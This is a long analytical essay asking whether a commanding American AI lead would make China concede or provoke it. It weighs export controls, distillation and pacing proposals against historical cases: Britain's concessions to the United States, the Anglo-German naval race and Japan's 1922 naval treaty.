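# Whether a commanding AI lead deters rivals or provokes them

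## The question, the terms and the possible responses of a trailing state

The United States leads in artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that matters for military and economic power. China is the most important trailing state, meaning a state that is behind but could still matter. Strategists disagree about how China would react to a commanding American lead, meaning one it could not expect to close soon, and so about whether the United States should try to build such a lead.

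The concession prediction is that rivals stop competing for first place or accept terms that the leader sets. With nobody close behind, the leader then has a safety margin, which is time it can spend on making AI safe before anyone overtakes it. The provocation prediction is that rivals who see a large lead race harder and turn hostile, and may combine against the leader or attack it while they still can. Scholars of international relations disputed the same point long before AI. They asked whether weaker states oppose the strongest one (balancing) or side with it (bandwagoning), and whether superior strength restrains an aggressive rival (the deterrence model) or makes a frightened one more hostile (the spiral model).

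### Frontier models, compute and export controls

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A company trains one by feeding huge quantities of text, code and other data through a program that adjusts itself until it performs well. The finished model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training the model and running it both require many thousands of specialised chips. The field calls this computing power compute, and for more than a decade most gains in capability have come from using more of it.

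American companies such as Nvidia design the best of these chips, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the manufacturing, memory and machinery. That gives Washington a means of holding China back. Its export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, bar the sale of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. But smugglers still move chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent the same hardware in data centres in Southeast Asia because American law covers the sale of a chip and not its remote use. Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation.

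### The reasoning behind each prediction

A strong form of the concession prediction appears in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic argues that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 if Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation. It expects this lead to deter aggression, draw other countries towards the United States, and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In a close race, it expects companies on both sides to feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments to hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is a scenario, and Anthropic has a commercial stake in it because cheaper Chinese models threaten to take its customers.

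Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work keeps up. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He wants democracies to have the largest possible lead because he thinks they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier essay from Situational Awareness, similarly argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation.

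Concession and a safety margin can each occur without the other, though advocates usually present them together. A rival may race as hard as it can and still fail to close the gap, which gives the leader its margin without any concession. A rival may also give up on first place and then sabotage the leader's data centres. The leader also has to be willing to use the time it has gained. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A government that always wants a longer lead before it slows down has no safety margin in practice, whatever its rival does.

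The main argument that a lead provokes rivals is that they may see a closing window in which to act. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a lead Americans regard as a cushion could look to Beijing like a last chance. He relays a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research group, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Political scientists call this preventive action, meaning sabotage or war that a state begins now because it expects to be worse placed later. The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* reverses the roles. It imagines that China is ahead, that its public models seem about six months better than the American ones, and that Washington has few informants left who could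 tell it how large the real lead is. The exercise shows that such a fear would be reasonable, but whether governments act on such fears has to be judged from the historical record.

Both predictions depend on how much first place is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that AI will confer one, because Chinese labs follow closely and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. If AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, a trailing state has a very strong reason to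 stop the leader. If second place is tolerable, a trailing state loses little by conceding, but the leader also has less to bargain with.

### What a trailing state can do

A trailing state has more choices than surrender and war, and several of them fit neither prediction neatly.

| Response | What the trailing state does | Which prediction it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | Stops competing for first place, or accepts the leader's terms | Concession |
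| Join the leader | Sides with it for protection or gain (bandwagoning) | Concession |
| Hedge | Cooperates with the leader while building the means to do without it | Concession at first; provocation if it later uses those means against the leader |
| Catch up alone | Puts its own money and people into closing the gap (internal balancing) | Provocation, if the lead caused the extra effort |
| Follow closely and copy | Stays a short distance behind by learning from the leader's work | Neither fully; it shrinks the safety margin |
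| Build a coalition | Pools resources with other states against the leader (external balancing) | Provocation |
| Bargain | Offers restraint or goods in exchange for something it wants | Concession, if the leader's lead extracted the terms |
| Sabotage or attack | Damages the leader's programme or goes to war (preventive action) | Provocation |

Copying is the hardest of these responses to classify. A state that copies leaves first place to someone else, which resembles a concession, but it also keeps the lead from becoming commanding. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares copying to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind needs less effort to keep pace because the rider in front blocks the wind. Chinese labs distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already proved, and buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price.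 *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes China as an aggressive fast follower and concludes that neither country is likely to get far enough ahead for lasting dominance. If that is right, the concession prediction will rarely be tested in AI, because it requires a commanding lead.

When a trailing state tries to catch up on its own, its motive can be unclear. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the Trump administration was open in September 2026 to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing avoided them to develop its own industry. That sacrifice fits the provocation prediction. But governments also protect domestic industries for jobs and prestige, and a state may want its own chips however far ahead its rival is.

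Bargaining depends on which side needs the deal. Before a US–China dialogue planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, urged the two governments to discuss the loss of human control over AI and ways to moderate the pace of development. Anthropic expects such talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. The nuclear precedent that Drexel cites is weak support for that expectation, since the American monopoly lasted four years and the main arms-control agreements came later, between two nuclear powers. China also has its own goods to trade. NDTV describes a 2025 truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, minerals used in missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. A trailing state that bargains this way uses strength in one field to offset weakness in another, and the result is not a concession on AI.

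### Lead, intentions and denial

People who argue about "the lead" often mean different things by it: how far ahead the leader is, what it appears to intend, or the steps it takes to keep others behind. A trailing state may react to any of these.

The size of the lead depends on how it is measured. In 2026, the United States was about half a year ahead of China in models. Its lead in compute was much larger, about nine to one according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), and about sixteen to one between the leading labs of each country in the estimate that ChinaTalk uses. Bauschard objects to the phrase "leading in AI" altogether, because one country may have the better model while the other has more robots and more factories that use AI. His objection matters especially for the provocation prediction, because a rival fears capabilities that someone could use against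 it, and a higher benchmark score may not reflect such a capability.

Intentions are what the rival infers from the leader's words and conduct. In his essay, Amodei proposed slowing down and included a step for coordination with authoritarian governments. He also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked for tighter limits on Chinese access to chips. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which presented the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, grants that the case for export controls may be sound. He objects to the language because he thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate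 after being described that way. A leader could change its language without giving up any of its lead.

Denying rivals advanced technology is harder to give up. Chhabra (2025), setting out Anthropic's position in testimony to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American effort to slow Chinese companies is itself the source of the danger, that it risks conflict, and that it has already impeded an international framework for AI safety. On that account, a leader that stayed ahead by its own work alone might provoke much less hostility. But if Chhabra is also right, the United States cannot have a large lead without denial, and would have to either accept the hostility or give up the lead.

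Denial may also change what the rival stands to lose. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, points out that a China fully independent of the American economy would risk less by invading Taiwan. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times opinion column, defends the policy of letting Chinese developers use American chips in offshore data centres because it took business from China's own chipmakers. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the export controls, so the controls did not cause them. The dates show that China already wanted its own industry, but they leave open whether the controls made it try harder.

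### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody can observe what a rival would have done if the lead had been smaller. When China spends heavily on chips while it is behind, one observer sees a reaction to provocation and another sees a plan that Beijing would have followed anyway. Even the narrower question of how far China would trail without distillation involves guesswork. ChinaTalk puts that gap at 13 to 14 months, compared with the actual six or seven. It starts from the compute gap, which on past trends should put American labs about 13 months ahead, and assumes that distillation wins back about half of that. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, and the calculation covers only what Chinese labs could do, not what the Chinese government would have attempted against a weaker leader.

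A rival's effort also affects the size of the lead. A state that gives up falls further behind, while one that races hard narrows the gap. Simply comparing rivals may therefore wrongly suggest that large leads make rivals passive, when passivity produced the large leads. Researchers can guard against this mistake by checking whether the rival's effort changed after the lead did.

A state may also concede in one field while it competes in another. Anthropic divides the contest into model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by spreading cheap ones faster. If Beijing left the frontier to American companies and put its money into factories and exports, it would be conceding on model intelligence while still competing on adoption and distribution.

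Motives are no easier to establish. Wang notes that Beijing had claimed Taiwan for about seven decades before anyone connected the island with AI, so even an attack on Taiwan would not by itself show that the American lead had provoked it. Public statements are poor evidence too. Chinese executives complain that they lack chips, but they have an interest in complaining because they want to buy them. Officials and state media call the controls futile, and Anthropic suspects the officials of trying to influence Washington.

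### Observations that count for each side

Four observations would favour the concession prediction:

- The trailing state cuts its effort, measured in money, people or priority, after the lead widens. Poor results are not enough, because a state can try harder and still fail.
- It accepts terms that it refused when the gap was smaller, and gets little in return.
- Other states move towards the leader and stop building alternatives.
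- The leader actually slows down for safety, and nobody overtakes it.

The provocation prediction would gain from a different set:

- Effort rises above its earlier trend after the lead widens, and officials give the lead as their reason.
- The trailing state gives up real benefits, such as cheaper or better foreign technology, in order to depend less on the leader.
- States with little else in common pool their resources against the leader.
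- Sabotage or war follows, and records show that the decision-makers expected their position to get worse.

Some evidence supports neither deterrence nor provocation. A rival that continues an old programme at the same pace has not reacted to the lead, and one that copies the leader has reacted to an opportunity. If a rival's effort jumps right after a new export ban but not after the leader releases a new model, the rival's loss of access to technology is the more likely cause, and the case does not show whether the size of the lead matters.

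## 1895–1906: Why Britain gave way to the United States

Between 1895 and 1906, Britain let the United States become the dominant power in the Americas without a war. Writers who expect rivals to concede cite this case more than any other. The Hoover Institution (2017), describing *Safe Passage* by the foreign-policy scholar Kori Schake, calls the longer transition from British to American dominance the only peaceful one in history.

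Britain is an unusual example of a trailing state because it still had the world's largest navy. It was falling behind in industrial output and was weak on land in North America. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, and Paul Kennedy counted battleships in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
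| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Battleships, 1883 | 38 | 0 |
| Battleships, 1897 | 62 | 11 |

Kennedy's count for 1897 also gives France 36 battleships and Russia 18. The two were allies, and Britain had only eight more battleships than they had combined. Adding the 11 American ships would have eliminated that margin. Britain also could not have sent its whole fleet across the Atlantic, because it had to guard its home waters and its trade routes to Asia.

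### Venezuela, 1895–96

In July 1895 the American Secretary of State, Richard Olney, pressed Britain to accept arbitration of Venezuela's border dispute with the colony of British Guiana. Citing the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European expansion in the Americas, he declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British Prime Minister, did not reply until December, when he refused, expecting British military superiority to make the Americans back down. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland sent Congress a message that indirectly threatened war, and Salisbury then accepted arbitration. Adams (2002), in *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?*, a thesis based on British archives, calls Cleveland's message the turning point.

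Britain's position in Europe changed, though the naval balance could not have changed much in so short a time. On 3 January 1896 the German Kaiser congratulated Paul Kruger, president of the Transvaal in southern Africa, on defeating a British raid. Relations with Germany soured, and people in Britain increasingly doubted that the country could beat the United States without losing part of Canada.

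Britain conceded a principle in the Venezuelan boundary dispute but lost very little land. By accepting arbitration, it recognised that Washington had a say in the matter, which Salisbury had denied. In 1899 the tribunal awarded most of the disputed territory to British Guiana. Because Britain lost so little by yielding, the case is weak evidence of how a state would behave if it stood to lose something it needed.

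### The canal, 1900–01

The Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850 bound Britain and the United States to cooperate on any canal across Central America and forbade both to fortify it. Americans lost patience with it during their war with Spain in 1898, when the warship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco around South America to the Caribbean. In February 1900 John Hay, the Secretary of State, and Sir Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador, signed a treaty that let the United States build and run a canal alone but kept it open to all warships in wartime. The Senate then added amendments, including one that let American forces override these neutrality rules to defend the United States.

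Pauncefote advised London to accept the changes. The Cabinet refused and decided to rely on the 1850 treaty until the Americans broke it. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, would have preferred no canal, because a canal would strengthen the American fleet. Lord Lansdowne, Foreign Secretary since November 1900, objected mainly to how the Senate had acted. He complained that the amendments had been "thrown down upon the floor" for Britain to pick up and swallow.

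Hay reopened the talks, and by July 1901 Lansdowne was telling the Cabinet that it could be less strict because Hay had approached the talks "in a very different spirit". Lansdowne now argued that the ban on fortifications had never been of practical value. The second Hay–Pauncefote Treaty, signed in November 1901, gave the United States sole control of the canal and allowed it to station military police there and to suspend neutrality in wartime. Britain gave up its treaty right to a share in the project.

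Within a year, Britain had refused terms and then accepted similar ones, and the main change was that the Americans asked more courteously. This supports Falcucci's complaint that harsh language about China makes negotiation harder. But Lansdowne had thought from the start that the amendments mattered little in practice, so courtesy only helped him accept terms that Britain already found tolerable.

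### Alaska, 1901–03

The Yukon gold rush of 1897 made the location of the vague border between Canada and Alaska important. An Anglo-Russian treaty of 1825 had placed it along a line of coastal mountains, but explorers later found no such line. Canada claimed that the border cut across the mouths of the inlets, which would have given it ports on the Pacific. Americans had already settled on several of those inlets.

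Canada wanted Britain to withhold agreement on the canal until the Americans made concessions on Alaska, but London refused to link the two. Salisbury had earlier proposed an independent tribunal, but Washington would not let outsiders decide. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt told a British diplomat that he would leave Alaska alone until Britain's troubles in South Africa were over, and that he was then "going to be ugly". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge told the embassy's military attaché that Roosevelt would send troops into the disputed territory if trouble arose there.

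A convention of January 1903 set up a tribunal of six jurists, three from each side, to settle the Alaska boundary. Roosevelt appointed his Secretary of War and two senators, including Lodge, who had spoken publicly against the Canadian claim. The Colonial Office suggested that Britain might refuse to ratify the convention, but Lansdowne feared lasting ill will, and Britain exchanged ratifications before Canada had officially consented. In October the Lord Chief Justice of England voted with the Americans to give them an unbroken coastal strip, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the award. The award denied Canada the ports it wanted, and Britain's main loss was Canadian goodwill.

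### Squadrons and garrisons, 1903–06

Britain's two-power standard required a navy at least equal to the next two combined. In September 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, warned that Britain could not maintain this standard if the United States used all its resources to build ships. In practice, he measured British strength against France and Russia.

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military policy, decided in November 1903 to keep enough troops in Bermuda, Jamaica and St Lucia to deter European warships, but not to reinforce the islands against an American invasion. Britain also withdrew its naval squadrons from Halifax, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and Esquimalt, on the Pacific. In July 1905 it handed both garrisons to Canada.

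Officials had disagreed about how much Britain should do to defend Canada. Lord Roberts, the army's Commander-in-Chief, recorded a secret dissent in 1904, arguing that Britain should hold Halifax in a war with the United States. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who led the reorganisation of the fleet, would not have spent "one man or one pound" on Canada's defence. Arthur Balfour, Prime Minister from 1902, thought war with the United States improbable. When ministers considered stationing submarines at Halifax to reassure the Canadians, Fisher objected that the Americans would see them as a threat, and the committee dropped the idea.

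Britain reduced its effort in the region after the gap widened, which favours the concession prediction. But it moved those forces to places where it felt more threatened, so it had not given up competing in general. The United States kept enlarging its fleet after Britain pulled back, and in 1906 *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked the American navy second only to Britain's. The case therefore gives little support to the hope that a leader slows down once its rival withdraws.

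### Competing explanations

Christopher Layne, in *Kant or Cant* (1994), argues that Britain backed down over Venezuela because it was weak in North America and had dangerous rivals elsewhere. *The Weary Titan* (Friedberg, 1988) describes a piecemeal retreat by departments that never agreed on how far Britain had declined. Adams gives much evidence for this kind of explanation. Selborne and Lansdowne worried about France, Russia and Germany, and Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its disputes with France in 1904 for similar reasons. But threats elsewhere explain only why Britain needed to economise, not why it conceded to the United States but went on to compete with Germany in a naval race.

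Canada's position helps to explain why Britain gave way. Kenneth Bourne's *Britain and the Balance of Power in North America* (1967) follows the long dispute between the army and the navy over whether Britain could defend it. The writer Goldwin Smith pointed out in 1901 that the frontier was about 4,000 miles long and that one hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut off the Canadian Pacific Railway. But the danger was remote, and a British military report of 1903 showed that the United States was unprepared for an immediate invasion. Britain was therefore giving way to a country that could take Canada in a long war but showed little sign of trying to.

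American restraint made it safer for Britain to give way. Washington stayed neutral in Britain's war against the Boers of South Africa, and a 1903 proposal in Congress to ask on what terms Britain would cede Canada attracted little support. In *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain*, Burton describes Roosevelt as an architect of the friendship and traces his attitude to British cordiality during the Spanish-American War. Many Americans were grateful to Britain partly because they wrongly believed it had blocked German designs on the Philippines. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Charles Kupchan argues that British concessions came first, American restraint followed in return, and the two societies developed closer ties only afterwards. Roosevelt's threats over Alaska show that the United States was much more restrained in what it demanded than in how it demanded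 it.

Britain also gained from American dominance. In 1904 Roosevelt announced that the United States would police misconduct by Latin American governments. The Foreign Office welcomed this because British creditors would benefit and the navy would have one fewer region to look after.

Owen (1994), in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, gives a different account and uses the Venezuelan crisis as one of his four cases. He argues that citizens who see another country as a fellow democracy oppose war with it, and that elections and free speech give their opposition weight. The argument depends on how each side sees the other, and almost no Americans regarded England as a democracy when they fought it in 1812. Schake's view is similar, and a review in Providence (2019) summarises it as Americans and Britons increasingly seeing themselves in each other. Stephen Rock's *Why Peace Breaks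 Out* (1989) explains the peace by the similarity of the two societies, their interests in different regions and the limited competition between their economies.

Some British leaders did feel a kinship with the United States. Balfour said in January 1896 that war between the two countries would have something of "the unnatural horror of a civil war". But Lansdowne, who made most of the concessions, never appealed to kinship in the private letters that Adams examined, though he did so publicly when it was useful. The two countries had also shared a language throughout a century of hostility, so language alone cannot explain the change.

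Power and low stakes better explain why Britain yielded, but shared institutions and sentiment probably help explain why it yielded so calmly and then stopped preparing for war. *IV. Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903*, a history of the period, also attributes the American victories to power and strategic advantage, and notes that they caused little resentment in Britain.

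### The conditions applied to the United States and China

These conditions were all present at once, so this case alone cannot show which were necessary. They can still be compared with China's position in AI.

| Condition when Britain gave way | Is it present for China in AI? | Which way this cuts |
|---|---|---|
| It faced greater threats elsewhere | No, the United States is its main rival | Against concession |
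| It lost nothing vital | Doubtful, because AI affects military and economic power generally | Against, unless second place is tolerable |
| The stronger state could seize something it could not defend | Only in part, through American influence over chip supplies | Against, because China can find ways around the controls |
| It expected to fall further behind | Unclear, with a small gap in models and a large one in compute | Against concession, but also against attack |
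| The stronger state wanted limited things | Not so far | Against, though Washington could change this |
| It gained from the other's dominance | Possibly, through access to better chips | Towards concession, if Washington offers access and Beijing wants it |
| The two societies trusted each other | No | Against |

The difference in threats is the biggest obstacle to applying the British case to China. When Britain settled with the United States, it could use the ships and money it saved against rivals nearer home. China would also save money if it stopped competing in AI, but it has no enemy more dangerous than the United States to spend it on.

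A state that expects to decline has reason to settle early, while it still has something to trade. Britain's treaty right over the canal, for example, would have been worth less if the Americans had broken the treaty. China is close behind in AI models and is building its own chip industry, so it has reason to wait and less reason to gamble on sabotage or war. If the gap in compute convinced Beijing that it could never catch up, it would have more reason to settle, as Britain did, but also a stronger motive for preventive action. The British case gives little help in judging which motive would prevail, because Britain could give way without risking its survival.

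American policy could change some of the other conditions, including the limits on its demands. In the 1900s Washington asked for a canal, a strip of coast and a say in its own hemisphere's affairs. Amodei now wants democracies to have the largest possible lead in AI. Qian found no agreement in Washington about how large a lead would be enough, and Beijing cannot accept a demand with no stated limit.

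How a concession would look at home also matters. Before the second canal treaty, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, predicted the Americans would claim that Britain had "yielded everything", and he asked Lansdowne to have a despatch ready to prove otherwise. A Chinese government that had presented American pacing proposals as a bid for monopoly would need at least as strong a defence if it later accepted them, and American officials would make that defence harder if they announced a victory.

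## 1898–1936: Germany and Japan behind a stronger naval power

While Britain gave way to the United States in the Americas, it was determined to stay ahead of Germany at sea. Germany challenged the British fleet from 1898 and in 1913 accepted that it would not catch up. In 1922 Japan signed a treaty that limited its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one, and stayed in the treaty until the end of 1936. Both states accepted a lower rank for a time and later went to war with the states ahead of them.

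### Tirpitz's risk fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's Imperial Naval Office in 1897. *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915) counts 14 German battleships against 54 British ones at about that time. Hurd, a British journalist writing in wartime, is hostile about German motives, but his lists of ships are useful.

Tirpitz's first Navy Law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships within six years and fixed the age at which the navy would replace each one. The Reichstag, the German parliament, could therefore no longer cut the programme year by year, as it had cut his predecessor's. Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured a parliamentary committee that nobody intended a new plan. Then Britain went to war with the Boers, and British warships seized a German mail steamer off Africa. Tirpitz used the public anger to pass a second law in 1900, which doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships.

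Tirpitz's planners set out the reasoning behind the law, later known as the risk theory, in the Imperial Naval Office's internal draft *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). They conceded that Germany could never catch up with Britain in overseas bases and cruisers, so it could not threaten British trade. But they argued that Britain had no army able to defend the country if its home fleet lost a battle, so a German battle fleet in the North Sea would make Britain afraid to fight even if the British fleet was larger. The public memorandum attached to the law added that a great naval power could rarely concentrate all its ships in one place, and that even if such a power won, its losses would leave it exposed to other rivals.

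Tirpitz believed that Britain needed 50 percent more ships than Germany to be sure of winning. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016) reports that he calculated that 60 German battleships would require 90 British ones, which Britain could neither afford nor man. His planners also expected Britain to fall behind because it had so many old ships to replace. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes the fleet as a means of making Britain accept Germany as an equal world empire. Germany could pursue that aim without expecting to have the larger navy.

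The risk theory depended on Britain's other rivals keeping it from concentrating its ships in the North Sea. But Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1904–05, and Britain, which had already reached agreements with Japan and France, settled its disputes with Russia in 1907. Britain could then concentrate its ships there.

### The Dreadnought and the laws of 1906 and 1908

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The ship carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster. It made almost every existing battleship obsolescent, so Britain gave up some of the value of its large older fleet to restart the competition with a new type of ship that only it was building.

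Fisher, who now headed the Royal Navy, expected the new ship to paralyse German building. Germany had kept its battleships small enough to pass through the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. To match the *Dreadnought*, it would have to widen the canal, which took until the summer of 1914. At first Fisher was right. Hurd notes that Germany began no battleships between the summer of 1905 and July 1907 while its designers started again.

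Germany then built faster. A 1906 law added six large cruisers to the programme, and Germany planned three large ships of the new kind a year. A 1908 law cut the working life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements came due sooner. The same law set a rate of four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that.

Hurd's lists allow a comparison of how many battleships and battle cruisers of the new type each country began in each financial year.

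| Year | Britain | Germany | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | Britain begins the *Dreadnought* |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | German law of 1906 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | German law of 1908 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | British naval scare |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | German law of 1912 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | |

The first four rows fit neither prediction well. Germany increased its effort after Britain took the lead with a new technology, which is consistent with provocation, but Britain was slowing down in the same years. Hurd says that its Liberal government did this to limit armaments and set an example to other powers, and that Britain lost part of its advantage as a result. By 1908–09 Germany was starting twice as many ships as Britain. A government that slows its AI development unilaterally could see the same result, although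 Germany in 1908 was also following a plan that Tirpitz had wanted since before the *Dreadnought*.

Historians disagree about whether Britain built the *Dreadnought* with Germany in mind. Revisionists argue that the navy worried mainly about French and Russian cruisers attacking British trade, and that it used the German threat to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann rejects this, pointing out that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century and that Britain answered it mostly with battleships, the type of ship Germany was building. Bönker takes a middle position, arguing that other threats shaped British policy until well after 1906 and that Germany became a primary concern only later. If he is right, the first German increase was partly a reaction to a lead that Britain had not built to defeat Germany.

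### The eight ships of 1909 and the 16:10 ratio

In early 1909 British ministers began to suspect that Germany was secretly building battleships faster than its naval law allowed. The Cabinet was divided between ordering four new battleships and ordering six. It agreed on four, with four more if German building required them, and after a public campaign it ordered all eight. Germany did not complete ships at the pace the Admiralty had feared, so Britain had doubled its order partly because of a mistaken estimate.

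Many Germans believed that the Royal Navy would attack their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in the Napoleonic Wars. Fisher had suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who dismissed the idea, so in this case the leading power rather than the trailing one considered preventive action.

Britain paid for the ships with new taxes in the People's Budget of 1909, even though the budget caused a constitutional crisis. British designers also made each class bigger, faster and better armed, so every ship Germany needed to keep up cost more. By 1912 the German naval estimates were nearly £23 million a year, about twice what the law of 1900 would have required. Germany found it much harder to raise new taxes, and critics inside and outside the government wanted the money for the army.

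Richard Haldane, the British Secretary of War, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore an agreement. The Germans wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not give, and Tirpitz blocked any compromise on ships. In March Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two ships for each one Germany added to its programme.

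Germany went ahead with another law, but it added only three battleships over several years, where Tirpitz had wanted a permanent rate of three large ships a year. The law did more for the fleet's readiness, keeping nearly four-fifths of the ships fully manned all year, and it provided for 72 submarines. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept Churchill's ratio.

Accepting 16:10 was a smaller retreat in numbers than it seems, because he had originally aimed for two-thirds of British strength, which is 15:10. The greater loss was strategic. Britain had brought its modern battleships home to face Germany, and the German fleet could no longer be used to put pressure on Britain. Germany did not reach even 16:10. According to Bönker, Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction and Germany with 26, a ratio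 of about 17:10.

### How much Britain won

Britain plainly won the shipbuilding race. Seligmann calls Tirpitz's calculation wrong because Britain responded with more and better ships. Bönker says clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once who would win, although German naval leaders resisted admitting it until 1914.

The evidence that British building made Germany cut its effort is weaker. The German law of 1908, passed before Britain ordered its eight ships, had already scheduled the fall from four ships a year to two in 1912. More probably, British superiority and Germany's lack of money kept Tirpitz from getting that reduction reversed. Germany also had a growing reason to spend on its army instead. The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and the strength of the French and Russian armies alarmed its generals, and in 1913 the Reichstag approved an army increase of more than 100,000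 men.

Germany conceded the naval race, where Britain led, and put more effort into its army, where Britain was weak. This did not make Britain safer. The German army threatened France and Belgium, whose independence Britain was prepared to fight for, and invaded both in August 1914. In 1917, German submarines came much closer to defeating Britain than German battleships ever did.

The end of the naval race did not repair relations between Britain and Germany. Bönker thinks that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, and that diplomats had learned to set the naval question aside, but he argues that years of hostility had left less room for diplomacy. He also thinks that defeat in the race added to a panic among German elites about losing their place as a world power, and that without this panic Germany would not have taken the risks it took in July 1914. The panic resembles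 the fear behind preventive action, but the growth of the Russian army alarmed German generals at least as much, so defeat in the naval race cannot fully explain why Germany took those risks.

The German concession lasted eighteen months before war broke out, which is too short to show whether it would have held. It depended on Britain continuing to build ships and on the German army competing for funds. No treaty formalized it, and Germany received nothing in return. It never gave Britain a safety margin, because Britain could keep the ratio only by building four or five large ships a year.

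### Japan accepts 60 per cent

Japan's concession in 1922 was part of a bargain in which the leading power also gave up a good deal. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, all less than eight years old, while the United States was building what it called a "Navy Second to None". By 1921 the navy was taking about a third of the Japanese government's budget. President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington and was ready to threaten them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes that he would talk patiently at first, but that if the others refused he would say "God damn you, it's a race!"

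Hughes proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many they already had, and fix their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners, like Tirpitz, assumed that an attacker needed a fleet about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and Japan could hope to win. At the 60 per cent Hughes proposed, it would be 1.67 times the size, more than the planners thought an attacker needed.

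Japan accepted 60 per cent after the United States promised not to strengthen its defences in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong. Japan accepted a similar limit on its outlying islands. An American fleet would have found it very difficult to fight near Japan without a strong base there, so these limits made up for much of the ten percentage points Japan had given up. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap.

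Japan gave up a great deal as well. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* records that it abandoned fourteen unfinished or planned ships and kept ten, totaling 315,000 tons, while the United States kept eighteen. Japan also lost its British alliance, which Washington distrusted, and received a much weaker four-power pact instead.

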